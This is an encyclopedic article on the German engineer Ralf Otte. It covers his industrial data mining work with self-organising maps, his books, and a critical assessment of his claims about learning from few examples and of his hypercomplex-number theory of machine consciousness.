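# Ralf Otte: career, books and public views on artificial intelligence

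## Education, industry posts and the professorship in Ulm

Ralf Otte is a German electrical engineer and professor of industrial automation and artificial intelligence (AI) at Technische Hochschule Ulm, a university of applied sciences in southern Germany. German-language readers know him for his introductory books on AI, including *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies* (2019), and for his unusual views on machine consciousness. He holds that AI running as a program on an ordinary digital computer can never be conscious, but that other kinds of hardware could one day have a rudimentary consciousness. Before becoming a professor in Ulm, he spent more than two decades in industry, mostly working on data mining, the search for usable patterns in large collections of recorded measurements.

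Most of the dates in Otte's biography come from him or his publishers. According to a short career summary from his website, reproduced by the online book marketplace AbeBooks, he received a doctorate on neural networks in 1998, headed a data mining centre and business intelligence "in an international corporation" from 1992 to 2004, was chief executive of a Swiss data mining company from 2004 to 2015, and has held his professorship since 2015. The summary names neither company. Conference papers, patent filings and library records fill some of the gaps, but in a few places they don't quite match the summary.

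### The doctorate

Otte comes from electrical engineering and information technology and worked on artificial neural networks very early, according to Karsten Wendland, a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who introduced him in a podcast in September 2020. Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) published the transcript as *In der heutigen KI ist kein Geist* ("There is no mind in today's AI"). Otte insisted more than once in the podcast that he is an engineer, not a philosopher.

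An artificial neural network is a mathematical model made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines the results and passes on a number. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network fits a set of examples.

In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples and an algorithm that derives the rule for a task from them, instead of writing the rule by hand. Neural networks are one kind of machine learning, and the language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks with billions of weights. Decision trees, which sort cases by a sequence of simple questions, are another kind.

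The German National Library holds a 1998 University of Dortmund dissertation that is almost certainly Otte's, *Selbstorganisiernde Merkmalskarten zur multivariaten Datenanalyse komplexer technischer Prozesse* ("Self-organising feature maps for the multivariate data analysis of complex technical processes"). It is 134 pages long, uses the power station as its example, and was published in 1999 by Shaker in Aachen. The dissertation's year matches the one Otte gives for his doctorate, and its subject matches that of the patent applications he was working on at the time, one of them with Karl Goser, a professor at Dortmund.

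A self-organising map, which the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982, is a neural network whose units form a grid. If the map is used for a boiler with twelve sensors, each unit holds twelve weights, one per sensor. In training, the algorithm takes one set of readings, finds the unit whose weights are closest to them, and shifts the weights of that unit and its neighbours towards the readings. After many rounds, neighbouring units represent similar conditions of the boiler, so the flat grid shows which twelve-dimensional readings are close to each other.

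In *Verfahren zur Prozessvisualisierung* ("Method for process visualisation"), a European patent application, Otte, Speh and Goser (1998) used the example of a heat recovery boiler, mapping twelve of its measured quantities onto a grid of 8 by 10 units. Operators usually looked at each quantity separately, and the map was meant to show them all the relevant quantities together and how they related. Otte, Speh and Goser rejected principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing many measurements into a few, because it can only project the data linearly. Their map shows the boiler's current state as a dot, which traces a line during a start-up. The operator can overlay this line on the one from an earlier, good start-up to see where they differ.

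Otte then moved from monitoring the plant to controlling it. His patent application *Verfahren zur Steuerung von Prozessvorgängen* ("Method for controlling processes"; Otte, 1999), which names him as sole inventor, uses twenty quantities and a map of 20 by 30 units. A bright channel on the map marks the permitted states during a cold start of the boiler. When the plant strays from a desired state, the method is supposed to supply the combination of changes that would bring it back, which an operator could otherwise find only by lengthy trial and error. The patent application is not evidence that the method worked well in a running plant.

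The second application, filed in June 1998, still lists Otte's title as *Dipl.-Ing.*, the German engineering diploma. So he probably received his doctorate in the second half of that year, unless the patent attorneys copied the title from the German filing of August 1997.

### ABB and the Swiss company

The Swiss-Swedish engineering group ABB applied for both patents. *New Approaches of Process Visualization and Analysis in Power Plants* (Otte and Goser, 1997), a conference abstract on the same method, gave Otte's affiliation as ABB Kraftwerksleittechnik, a German ABB company whose name means "power plant control technology". According to his summary, Otte spent the years from 1992 to 2004 with a single corporation. If so, that corporation was ABB, but the documents establish this only for the years around 1997.

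They also cast slight doubt on the job title. In 1997 Otte was publishing from a power plant control business and had not yet finished his doctorate. He may well have led a data mining centre by 2004, but probably not from 1992 on. I think the entry lists the whole period under his last and highest post, as career summaries often do.

The accounts of Otte's years in Switzerland differ in substance. According to Otte's summary, he ran a data mining company. Wendland said in his introduction that Otte had led a firm there that worked on modelling consciousness with mathematical and technical methods. Neither man named the firm, but Wendland and colleagues record Otte as saying that he had worked in Switzerland for a company with a very open-minded owner. He identified the company as the Bühler Group and the owner as a Mr Bühler. Bühler supplies technology for processing foods such as oats,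 peas and barley, and for applying thin coatings. Otte presumably headed a smaller company within the group.

Both descriptions of that company can be true. According to Otte, the owner asked him in 2006 or 2007 whether thought alone could influence material processes, and the experiment that followed drew him into the study of consciousness. Later in the same conversation he said this had started more than fifteen years earlier, which would mean 2005 or before. He was already chief executive on either date, so the company seems to have started in data mining and added consciousness research because the owner was curious about it. Otte's publications fit this order. He published a book on data mining in 2004, the year of his move, and a first volume on the theory of mind in 2011, while he was still in Switzerland.

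### The chair in Ulm

The *Technische Hochschule* in Ulm is a university of applied sciences, separate from Ulm University, the research university in the same city. It offers practice-oriented teaching in engineering and related subjects. Its professors normally need several years of work experience outside a university before they can hold a chair, and Otte had far more than that.

Research at Technische Hochschule Ulm (THU) is similarly practical. Industry 4.0 is the German label for factories with digitally connected machines, and THU's *Industry 4.0 research area* page emphasizes lean processes and technologies for assembly, manufacturing and logistics, such as robotics. The university says it aims to support workers and never to replace them.

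Sources describe Otte's professorship differently. His own summary gives the field as automation technology and AI. Campus Verlag, which published one of his books in 2021, gives it as industrial automation and AI, and his 2020 data mining handbook gives it as process automation and AI. THU's *Industrie 4 0* page lists him among the university's research contacts, in the Institute for Automation Systems, with the field "Industrial Automation" and no mention of AI. That list covers each professor's contribution to one research area, so the omission need not mean much, but it does suggest that automation is the core of the post.

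Descriptions of his research differ more. Campus Verlag named machine vision and the study of consciousness in machines as his main fields. An undated author note from the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, instead mentions AI methods on quantum computers. Otte and his publisher mention the consciousness work, but the university's entry does not. According to his other publisher, Hanser, he gives practical courses and advises companies in addition to his university lectures, and has worked on AI projects for thirty years. Campus Verlag wrote "over 25 years" in 2021. Both figures are about right if counted from 1992.

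### The books

Otte has written technical books for industry, speculative books on the mind, and popular books that draw on both. The first of the technical books, *Data Mining für die industrielle Praxis* (Otte, 2004), presented data mining methods to engineers and plant managers. He wrote it with Viktor Otte, who held a chair of engineering design at the University of Wuppertal. The publisher billed it as the first book in German to present these techniques for concrete industrial uses.

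Sixteen years later the same two men published a successor with a management consultant and a specialist in large data systems. In *Von Data Mining bis Big Data*, Otte, Wippermann and colleagues (2020) kept all the mathematical foundations of the 2004 book and told readers of that book that they would find nothing essentially new in those chapters. They also complained that other authors unjustly ignore self-organising maps, the method Otte worked with at ABB. The new material covers big data, meaning data whose volume, variety and speed are too great for older systems to handle, and the closing chapter covers learning from few examples and machine consciousness.

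That handbook overlaps heavily with *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies*, which Otte had written alone and published the year before. Otte and colleagues say that many methods and applications are nearly identical in the two books, while the "Dummies" volume covers decision trees and deep neural networks in more depth and the handbook does the same for data analysis.

*Versuch einer Systemtheorie des Geistes* ("Attempt at a system theory of the mind"; Otte, 2011) contains the first part of Otte's theory of the mind, in 91 pages. *Towards a System Theory of the Mind* (Otte, 2012), published in April 2012, is very probably an English translation of that part, since it has 92 pages and a closely matching subtitle. The 2016 German book (Otte, 2016) has a new title, which replaces "attempt" with "proposal", and is more than twice as long, at 206 pages. Anyone who reads only the English volume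 therefore gets an early and partial version of the theory.

In *Maschinenbewusstsein* ("Machine consciousness"), written for general readers, Otte (2021) explains what present AI can do and warns about where conscious machines might lead. The online bookseller Bookbot lists a second "Dummies" title, *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz*, without a year.

| Year | Book | Publisher | Readers | Subject |
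|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | *Data Mining für die industrielle Praxis* (with Viktor Otte) | Hanser | Engineers, plant managers, engineering students | Data mining in industry |
| 2011, English 2012 | *Versuch einer Systemtheorie des Geistes*, Part I; *Towards a System Theory of the Mind* | Cuvillier | Readers at ease with mathematics | First mathematical treatment of the mind-body problem |
| 2016 | *Vorschlag einer Systemtheorie des Geistes* | Cuvillier | Readers at ease with mathematics | Longer version of the theory, with a proposed solution |
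| 2019 | *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies* | Wiley-VCH | Beginners | Methods and uses of AI |
| 2020 | *Von Data Mining bis Big Data* (with three co-authors) | Hanser | Practitioners in industry | Data mining, big data, learning from few examples |
| 2021 | *Maschinenbewusstsein* | Campus | General public | Limits of present AI, prospects and risks of conscious machines |
| Not dated | *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz. Risiko und Chance für Dummies* | Wiley-VCH | General public | Risks and opportunities of AI |

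## Industrial data mining and learning from few examples

Otte's two data mining books came out of project work for factories and power stations. The biographical notes in the 2020 handbook by Otte and colleagues name employers that his own career summary leaves out. At ABB Process Industries he was responsible for data mining projects worldwide, and from 2004 he spent ten years running tecData AG, a Swiss business that did company-wide data analysis. Two of his co-authors had similar backgrounds. Boris Wippermann built up a technical consulting business at ABB in the late 1990s, and Viktor Otte advised manufacturers and car suppliers on data mining from the customer's side.

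Factories had stored measurements for decades, mostly to control their machines, and rarely looked at them again. According to its publisher, Otte's 2004 book centres on a guide to running projects that use these records. The hoped-for results range from predictions of how a process will behave to strategies for optimising whole factories.

### A project from the raw data to the plant

The handbook takes the work on the data through the following steps. The small examples here are illustrations.

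1. The engineer selects data from several systems and merges them into one table, with a column for each quantity and a row for each point in time. The clocks have to agree. If material takes forty minutes to pass through the plant, a quality reading at noon belongs with the oven temperature at 11:20.
2. Cleaning deals with gaps, inaccurate measurements and outliers. A temperature of zero may mean a broken sensor or a real shutdown. Some rows also contradict each other, because the same settings gave good products on one day and rejects on another.
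3. Transformation puts the quantities on comparable scales. Otherwise a pressure of 180 bar would swamp a valve position between 0 and 1.
4. The analysis depends on the question. Regression and neural networks look for relationships between quantities, clustering looks for groups of similar states, and decision trees produce rules that an engineer can read.
5. Interpretation weeds out false findings. Rejects and electricity use may rise together only because both rise in hot weather.
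6. Finally the company puts the result to use, either as recommended settings for the operators or as software connected to the running process.

Many of the practical problems had little to do with algorithms. In their preface, Otte and colleagues admit that early projects suffered from many basic mistakes. Teams allowed too little time and scope for supplying the data, underestimated the costs and were too optimistic about introducing the results into the plant. They add that anyone who has led such a project could tell the same story. They also think that companies still badly neglect preparation and often define the task from the point of view of the IT department instead of the business. They give no figures for the overruns and don't say which projects were their own. Their admission is still believable, since consultants have little to gain from inventing it.

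### The self-organising map at work

The training of the self-organising map, the grid-shaped neural network from Otte's doctorate, comes down to one short rule. For each new reading *x*, the algorithm changes the weights *w* of the units as follows:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + α · *h* · (*x* − *w*(old))

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. The factor *h* is 1 for the unit closest to the reading (the "winner"), smaller for its neighbours on the grid and close to 0 for distant units. Each unit therefore moves a fraction of the way towards the reading, and the fraction is largest for the winner. Both α and the neighbourhood size usually shrink during training.

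One example has three units in a row, A, B and C, and two process variables, steam flow and temperature, both scaled between 0 and 1. The new reading is (0.7, 0.7), α is 0.5, and *h* is 0.5 for direct neighbours.

| Unit | Weights before | Distance to the reading | Fraction of the way moved | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (neighbour) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.58 | one quarter | (0.325, 0.475) |
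| B (winner) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.22 | one half | (0.65, 0.60) |
| C (neighbour) | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.28 | one quarter | (0.85, 0.85) |

If the algorithm moved only the winning unit, it would still sort the readings into groups, but a unit's position on the grid would mean nothing.

The handbook includes cases from a sewage works, a power station and a chemical batch process. An earlier power station case, with figures, is in a US patent granted to ABB, *Method for analysis and display of transient process events using Kohonen map* (Otte, Rappenecker and Goser, 2001). The inventors described a boiler by eleven independent quantities and trained a Kohonen map (another name for a self-organising map) of 15 by 20 units on them. They coloured each unit by how much its weights differ from those of its neighbours. Light patches show the boiler's load states, nine in their example, and dark areas show the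 boundaries between them. A line on the map traces the boiler's state. In one example, it covers a start-up and load change over 250 minutes. In another, it shows a load change from 126 to 95 megawatts, overlaid on a good reference run.

When two lines diverge, the operator clicks on the units where they are furthest apart, and the program finds the quantities whose weights differ most. The inventors demonstrated this by comparing a unit for a load of 28 megawatts with one for 130. The biggest differences were in the boiler's steam output, feedwater intake and feedwater pressure. A boiler engineer would have expected that, because more power takes more steam. The example is therefore a good check that the map preserves the physical quantities, but it reveals nothing new. The patent doesn't name the plant or report a fault that the method caught.

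The complaint in the 2020 preface that hardly anyone mentions these maps is only partly fair. Finnish researchers applied them to pulp, steel and paper production, and Alhoniemi (2002) listed them as a keyword in a Helsinki doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised pattern recognition methods for exploratory analysis of industrial process data*. By 2020, however, most attention had moved to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. One likely reason is that companies can check a deep network's predictions against actual results, while somebody has to interpret the picture that a self-organising map produces.

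### Questions outside the training data

In December 2023 Otte gave a talk in Jena on whether AI can be conscious. In his slides, *Kann KI ein Bewusstsein haben?* (Otte 2023), he separated two "large practical hurdles" from the limits of software that he considers insurmountable. One hurdle is that learning systems are "very often" wrong when a question lies outside the range of their training data. In his closing summary, he used "mostly" instead of "very often".

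Suppose a plant has run a reactor only between 160 and 180 °C, with a yield of 60% at 160 °C, 65% at 170 °C and 70% at 180 °C. A straight line through these points predicts 67.5% at 175 °C, which is probably close. At 220 °C the same line predicts 90%. A decision tree trained on the same records would predict about 70%, because an ordinary tree cannot predict values outside the range in its training data. If the catalyst breaks down above 200 °C, the true yield might be 30%. An engineer could not have foreseen this drop from the records alone, even though both models fit them well.

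More computing power doesn't help with this. Otte also noted in the slides that certain AI systems are universal approximators. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough neural network can come as close as desired to any continuous function, but only within a bounded range of inputs.

The self-organising map has a version of the same problem, because some unit is always the closest to a reading, however strange, and so the map always displays some state. The European Patent Office's search report on Otte's 1998 application lists a paper on nuclear power plants whose title ends "some networks don't know that they don't know". Otte's partial remedy was to stop the training early, so that about half the units lay on the path of a normal start-up and the rest lay around it. An abnormal run can then appear away from the normal path. But the training examples were good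 start-ups, so the weights of the surrounding units do not come from real faults. Those units are useful for raising an alarm but much less reliable for predicting what the boiler will do next.

Otte's warning is sound for a model fitted to one plant's records, but too strong as a statement about machine learning in general. A model with the right physical law built in can predict well far outside the measured range. "Outside" is also hard to define when there are many variables. A new photograph has thousands of pixel values and, in the strict mathematical sense, almost never lies between the photographs in the training set, yet image recognition works. Accuracy depends on whether the pattern changes, as it does when the catalyst breaks down.

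Large pretrained models learn from a huge general collection of data before anyone gives them a particular task. A language model pretrained on the chemical literature may well produce the warning about the catalyst, even though this plant has never run at 220 °C, because other people have run the experiment and written about it. Its training data covers a much wider range of conditions than the plant's own, but that range is still limited and may not cover a plant with an unusual, unpublished process.

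### How many examples a person needs

The other practical hurdle Otte identifies is the amount of data that machine learning requires. His alternative is "small data", or solving a problem from very few examples. In the handbook, Otte and colleagues describe this as a half-forgotten approach rather than a new technology, and worry that masses of data can hide the core of a problem. They contrast induction, which extracts patterns from many records, with deduction, which draws conclusions from little or no data. For example, an engineer who knows that the water entering a boiler must come out as steam or drain away can suspect a leak if some is missing, without any training examples.

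Learning from few examples matters in factories. For his boiler map, Otte recommended about 30 examples per quantity, or about 600 for the twenty quantities he used. A plant quickly collects that many readings of normal operation, but it may never collect 600 examples of a particular fault.

In the 2023 slides, Otte wrote that a person needs up to 1,000 times fewer examples than deep learning to reach the same performance. He put the number of examples needed to tell dogs from cats at about 3 to 5 for a person and about 3,000 to 5,000 for deep learning. He also wrote that a person needs at most 1,000 kilometres of practice to learn to drive, while an AI needs more than a million "and is still not autonomous". He cited no study for these figures.

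The figure for dogs and cats is plausible for a network that starts from random weights, but it was already out of date as a description of deep learning in 2023. OpenAI's image model CLIP, released in January 2021, had learned from 400 million captioned pictures. It can sort dogs from cats without any additional training pictures. A user gives it the two words, and it picks the one that fits each picture better. Language models can likewise pick up many new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights.

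Otte could rightly object that this leaves out the examples used in pretraining, but his count for people also leaves out earlier examples. A child who learns the word "dog" from a few pictures has already spent years looking at animals, people and furniture. At twelve waking hours a day, a four-year-old has had about 17,500 hours of visual experience.

But pretraining uses far more data still. Looking at 400 million pictures for one second each would take about 111,000 hours, more than six times as long. This comparison is rough, since a child takes in several glances per second, though mostly of the same rooms and faces. The gap is clearer for language. A child hears or reads something like 100 million words by the early teens, while large language models train on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. People therefore probably do need much less data over a whole history of learning,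 and in language the difference is bigger than Otte's factor of 1,000. However, Otte counted the data needed for each new task, and by that measure the difference has often disappeared.

Otte argues that people need less data because the brain uses consciousness to process it, an idea the last main chapter of the handbook also develops. The numbers are no stronger evidence for this explanation than for more ordinary ones. Evolution has shaped the brain for seeing and moving, and children pick things up and turn them over instead of looking at random pictures.

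The driving figures have the same flaw. A learner driver brings about 17 years of seeing, walking and judging distances to the first lesson, and is still a worse than average driver after 1,000 kilometres. Otte's figure for machines was far too low. Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, and billions more in simulation. But his claim that the cars were "still not autonomous" was wrong without a qualification. When Otte gave his talk, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix and San Francisco, and by 2025 it had added Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars only drive in areas the company has prepared, so they don't yet match a person who can drive in an unfamiliar country.

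The most relevant advance for industrial data is probably TabPFN, a model for tables of numbers that researchers around Frank Hutter in Freiburg published in *Nature* in January 2025. They pretrained it on millions of artificial tables, and it outperformed established methods on real tables with up to 10,000 rows. An engineer can give it a small table of plant records and get predictions within seconds, without training a new network. This is close to what Otte means by small data, and it runs as software on an ordinary digital computer. The records must still be informative, because three yields between 160 and 180 °C do not determine the yield at 220 °C.

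## How he came to study consciousness, and the theory he proposed

### The random-number experiment

The Bühler owner's question about the power of thought led Otte's team to the work of Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research (PEAR), a laboratory that Robert Jahn, then dean of engineering at Princeton University, had founded in 1979. Its volunteers tried to shift the output of electronic random-number generators by willing it to change. Otte's first reaction, according to Wendland and colleagues, was that this was absurd, but his team then rebuilt the experiment.

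The team tested several hundred people. A generator produced a stream of zeros and ones, and the team set a goal for the day, such as more ones. The participants had only a screen that showed them the results. The team offered money because Otte believed people had to want the outcome. He said the overall results were not statistically significant.

He added, however, that "in individual cases" participants had been able to influence the generator. At the usual threshold of 5%, about one in 20 people with no special ability would appear to succeed by chance, or about 15 of 300 participants. A stricter threshold of 1% would still yield about three, with a 95% probability of at least one. Finding out whether a successful participant has a real ability requires testing that person again, and Otte didn't mention a retest.

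Otte had been more careful four years earlier, in *Vorschlag einer Systemtheorie des Geistes* (2016), where he reported that his team at Bühler had found no effect and that no other group had shown one either. He wrote that some individual results in the field had looked highly significant but counted as chance after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 300 participants, the correction lowers the threshold from 5% to about 0.017%.

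In 2000 PEAR and two German groups, in Freiburg and Giessen, published a joint attempt to repeat the Princeton results with 227 participants. The effect was about a tenth of the size found earlier and was not statistically significant. In 2006 Holger Bösch and two colleagues pooled 380 studies of this kind and found a tiny average effect, which was smaller in the larger studies. That pattern is typical when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

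Otte kept pursuing the question. He told Wendland that people obviously influence matter with their thoughts, since anyone can decide to raise an arm and then raise it. He was puzzled about how something immaterial could do this. But this is a puzzle only if the decision is immaterial, because if it is brain activity, nerves carry its effects to the arm.

### From unmeasurable consciousness to new wave functions

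Otte's theory rests on what he calls a confession of faith that conscious phenomena really exist and belong to nature. He distinguishes consciousness, which he sees as the counterpart of the human body, from mind, which he sees as the counterpart of matter in general and thinks is much more widespread. His theory also needs consciousness to be a separate thing with physical properties of its own, which is a stronger claim than that people are conscious, something hardly anyone denies. Something can really exist without being a separate thing, as a whirlpool does when water moves in a certain way.

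His next premise is that instruments don't detect consciousness. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows its structure and blood flow. When someone looks at a green wall, neither shows anything green in the tissue. In his 2023 slides, Otte objected to two ordinary explanations. He argued that if the green image is an illusion, something must still store the illusion. He also objected to the idea that the image is identical with the brain activity, because that activity is electrical and not coloured.

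Neither reply is convincing. A photo file of a green wall isn't green either, but it stores the colour, and the right program can recover it. Researchers can do something similar with brains. In 2023 Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto in Osaka reconstructed recognisable versions of pictures from MRI scans of people who had looked at them. Their result weakens the argument that the brain cannot be where the picture is stored, though it doesn't explain why seeing green feels like anything, which is still an open problem.

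Otte concludes from the failure of the instruments that conscious processes have no real-valued energy, meaning no energy that an ordinary number can express. This conclusion is hasty, because instruments also miss things that are very weak and properties that depend on how a whole system works together. Otte himself gave a good example in the 2016 book when he wrote that no physical instrument shows whether a cell is alive. Biologists explain life by the organisation of the cell's chemistry, without inferring a special kind of energy.

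Energies that are not real numbers are also less exotic than he suggests. Otte (2024), in *On a heuristic approach to the description of consciousness*, wrote that nobody had yet observed imaginary or complex energy states. A complex number has the form *a* + *b*i, where i² = −1, and *b*i is its imaginary part. Physicists have used complex energies since 1928, when George Gamow applied them to radioactive decay. They write the energy of an unstable state as

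*E* = *E*₀ − iΓ/2

Here *E*₀ is the ordinary energy. The probability that the state survives until time *t* is e^(−Γ*t*/ħ), where ħ is a constant of nature, so a larger imaginary part means faster decay. Experimenters routinely measure Γ. These states don't refute Otte, because they are parts of larger systems whose total energy is real, but they show that an energy with an imaginary part can still be detectable.

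Otte decided that complex numbers were not enough, because he could not use them to separate brain from mind. In the 2011 volume he proposed quaternions, which have three imaginary units, i, j and k. The mathematicians in his group found that quaternions didn't work either, and a year-long search for a better set of rules began. Otte required the new rules to allow for non-real energies, waves, a Fourier transform (a way of splitting signals into waves) and a version of the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics.

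The result has two halves. The units 1 and i form the ordinary complex numbers, which describe matter. The units j and k form a second half for mental processes, and the waves in it are Otte's "non-energetic wave functions". Their energies are multiples of k, which he reads as a sign that no instrument can register them. The rules he gives for the second half are easy to compare with ordinary complex arithmetic:

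| | Complex numbers (matter) | Second half (mind) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that changes nothing | 1 · 1 = 1 and 1 · i = i | k · k = k and k · j = j |
| Unit with a negative square | i · i = −1 | j · j = −k |
| Simple wave | cos *y* + i sin *y* | k cos *y* + j sin *y* |

The two columns contain the same arithmetic with different letters. Otte calls k imaginary, but in its own half it behaves exactly like the number 1. Multiplying a mental wave by 5k gives the same result as multiplying it by 5, so the arithmetic does not distinguish a "hypercomplex" energy of 5k from an ordinary energy of 5. The idea that these waves escape every instrument is therefore an extra assumption that the mathematics doesn't support.

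Otte describes finding the rules as a kind of discovery, but the full system is a version of the bicomplex numbers, which mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century. Using such numbers in physics is a respectable idea that the founders of quantum mechanics considered. According to FAU (2025), the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg, there is still no conclusive evidence that nature requires hypercomplex numbers, although physicists haven't ruled it out. Even if it did, the link to consciousness would need separate evidence.

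### How the mind is supposed to move a neuron

In Otte's theory, consciousness has to influence matter. If it did not, he wrote in 2024, he would have constructed a "ghost world" that nobody could ever study. In the 2016 book he answered an objection from the Frankfurt neuroscientist Wolf Singer, who had argued in 2002 that an immaterial mind would need energy to influence neurons, and that anything with energy is not immaterial. Otte replied that an electron has no definite energy before someone measures it, yet nobody denies that electrons have effects.

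But having no definite energy is different from having no energy. An unmeasured electron's wave function gives the probability of each possible energy, and all of those energies are real numbers. The electron can also gain or lose energy when it interacts with other particles. Otte's mental waves have no such connection to matter unless he adds one to his theory.

He tried to do this in the 2024 paper. Nobody can say why a radioactive atom decays at one moment and not another, so, Otte argued, an undetectable cause could be at work in such events. Mental waves might shift the probabilities of quantum events in the brain without breaking the conservation of energy. As mathematical support he offered a product of a material wave and a mental wave:

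e^(i*x*) · k e^(j*y*) = k e^(j(*x* + *y*))

He took this to show that a change in either half can cause a change in the other. His own rules imply otherwise. Take two numbers that each have a material part and a mental part:

(2 + 3k) · (4 + 5k) = 8 + 37k

If the 3 becomes 300, the result is 8 + 2710k. The mental part is much larger, but the material part is still 8. The same happens with every sum and product in the system, so matter can affect mind, but mind never affects matter. This is the ghost world that Otte wanted to avoid. He could add a separate physical law to connect the two, but the 2024 paper has no equation for one.

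Experiments also pose a problem for the theory. If minds shift the probabilities of quantum events, those events happen more or less often than quantum mechanics predicts. The random-number experiments looked for such a shift and didn't find one. Otte could answer that a mind only influences its own brain. Researchers would then need to look in the ion channels and synapses of living neurons, and he would have to say how big a shift to expect.

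In a more general defence on the podcast, he said that nobody can see or smell an electric field either, and that physicists discovered it through its effects. They put a charge *q* into the field *E* and measured the force, *F* = *qE*. This is a fair point about invisible things, but the formula predicts the strength of the force, and Otte has nothing comparable for the mind. An electric field also contains ordinary energy.

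The comparison fits poorly with his 2023 slides, where he wrote that conscious processes have no energy, therefore don't interact with measuring instruments, and are unmeasurable in principle. A neuron is a physical system like an electrode, so a process that cannot affect an electrode because it has no energy should not be able to affect a neuron either. By 2024 he had settled on a middle position, in which instruments can never register conscious states directly but can register some of their effects. That is consistent, but it removes the original reason for thinking that the states have no energy.

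### Seeing, and the hardware for it

As an engineer, Otte is interested in consciousness because he thinks it would make machines better at processing data. In the 2020 handbook, Otte and colleagues used the name "Mind Data" for the conscious processing they thought lets people learn from so few examples. They warned that readers might doubt this new and hypothetical approach. By 2023 he was calling the supposed physical store "hypercomplex data spaces", partly to avoid confusion with psychology and religion.

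His main example is vision. Signals from the eyes end up in the visual cortex at the back of the head, but people see objects out in front of them. According to Wendland and colleagues, Otte explains this by saying that non-energetic waves have no location in space, so the process in the brain and the object outside "coincide" and no rays need to leave the head. He avoids the word "entanglement" because quantum physicists would object that entangled particles need special preparation. A digital computer has only numbers in its memory, so in his view a car with cameras drives "completely blind". He said he had told a large car manufacturer this in a study.

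Wendland thought this wording could mislead. Otte had said that a brain can look outwards and a computer cannot, but he then said that nothing is projected and that inside and outside don't exist for these waves. Otte agreed that "looking out" was a simplification he used at conferences.

Virtual reality is a bigger difficulty for the theory. Someone wearing a headset can see a mountain that appears to be several kilometres away, but there is only a screen a few centimetres from their eyes, so the brain process has no mountain to coincide with. The usual explanation is that the brain estimates distance from differences between the two eyes' images and from other cues, such as movement. This explanation works for both real and virtual mountains. A car's computer can make similar estimates from several cameras or from laser pulses, so it can locate a pedestrian even though it may well experience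 nothing.

Otte thinks even ordinary computers have some mental processes. He largely agrees with panpsychism, the view that everything has some mental aspect, and applies it to grains of sand and single transistors. But he thinks consciousness arises only when a structure combines these processes, as the brain's networks do, and that transistors that store zeros and ones separately don't combine their mental processes.

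For this reason he wants only analog neuromorphic computers, whose hardware is built like a network of neurons. They would use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has flowed through them. The resistance serves as the weight between two neurons, so in Otte's view quantum effects in the material take part in the network directly. A digital neuromorphic chip still turns every weight into zeros and ones. He hoped a five-euro chip could recognise traffic lights and pedestrians with a tenth of the neurons that a car needs today. In the 2021 book, Otte called elementary forms of consciousness "almost" unavoidable in neuromorphic machines, but admitted that experts dispute many of the results he presents.

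However, transistors also depend on quantum physics, and a network of memristors uses only the resistance that results from the atomic processes. A digital chip can store that resistance as a number and imitate the noise. Otte would have to show that the memristors do something the digital copy cannot. He told Wendland that philosophers would only listen once he had built a machine a thousand times better than today's. Such a machine would be impressive, but its advantage could have ordinary engineering causes, since analog chips can save a lot of time and power.

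Otte rejects as completely wrong a better-known theory that also ties consciousness to hardware, integrated information theory. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004. It measures how much the parts of a system influence one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Otte was responding to Wendland, who had described the theory as implying that a self-driving car would suddenly become conscious once it integrated enough information. But Tononi and Christof Koch, another guest on the podcast series, hold that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness whatever program it runs, and that neuromorphic hardware could have much more.

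Otte is closer to them than he seems to realise. All three think that rudimentary consciousness or mind may be widespread and that the physical structure has to integrate it. But Tononi's theory doesn't require new physics. In principle, someone could calculate his measure from the known causes and effects in a system, though not in practice for a whole brain. His theory is very controversial, and in 2023 more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

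### The experiments announced in 2023

In the December 2023 slides, Otte announced two experiments on quantum computers, which he also considers suitable hardware. One would compare a neural network on a quantum computer with an ordinary artificial neural network at tasks such as classifying images, using extremely few training examples. He named IBM and the German company Q.ANT as possible suppliers of the machine.

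Better performance by the quantum network would not be enough to support his theory, because the network might have a better design for the task. A stronger test would also simulate the quantum network on an ordinary computer, which is possible for small networks. If the real machine learned from fewer examples than an exact simulation that included its noise, the difference would need an explanation other than the network's design.

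In the other, much bolder experiment, one quantum computer, for example in Germany, would carry out special calculations, and Otte would check whether they influenced the results of another about 6,000 km away, for example in the United States. The machines would have no physical contact and would not be entangled. The experiment would test the hypothesis that their results are independent. Otte thought this hypothesis might fail because he believed hypercomplex data spaces are "very probably" not bound to one place.

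He wrote that this does not contradict the no-communication theorem, according to which nobody can send a message just by measuring one of two entangled particles. But if the experiment gave a positive result, an operator in Germany could send a message by choosing between two calculations, and a colleague in America could work out the choice from the changed results. If the influence were instant, the message would travel faster than light.

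The experiment could also find correlations for ordinary reasons. Two machines from the same manufacturer may share software and calibration routines, which can produce correlations without any mysterious connection. As in the random-number experiment, 1,000 comparisons at a 5% threshold would yield about 50 false positives. And because Otte said only that independence *might* fail, a negative result would be weak evidence against his theory.

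He does not appear to have published results from either experiment. In the 2024 paper, Otte acknowledged that proof and experimental data were missing and promised a "Turing test for consciousness" in later articles. Three of that paper's five references are to his own work. Otte (2025), in *Beyond algorithm-based AI concepts*, returned to the subject of generating consciousness on machines.

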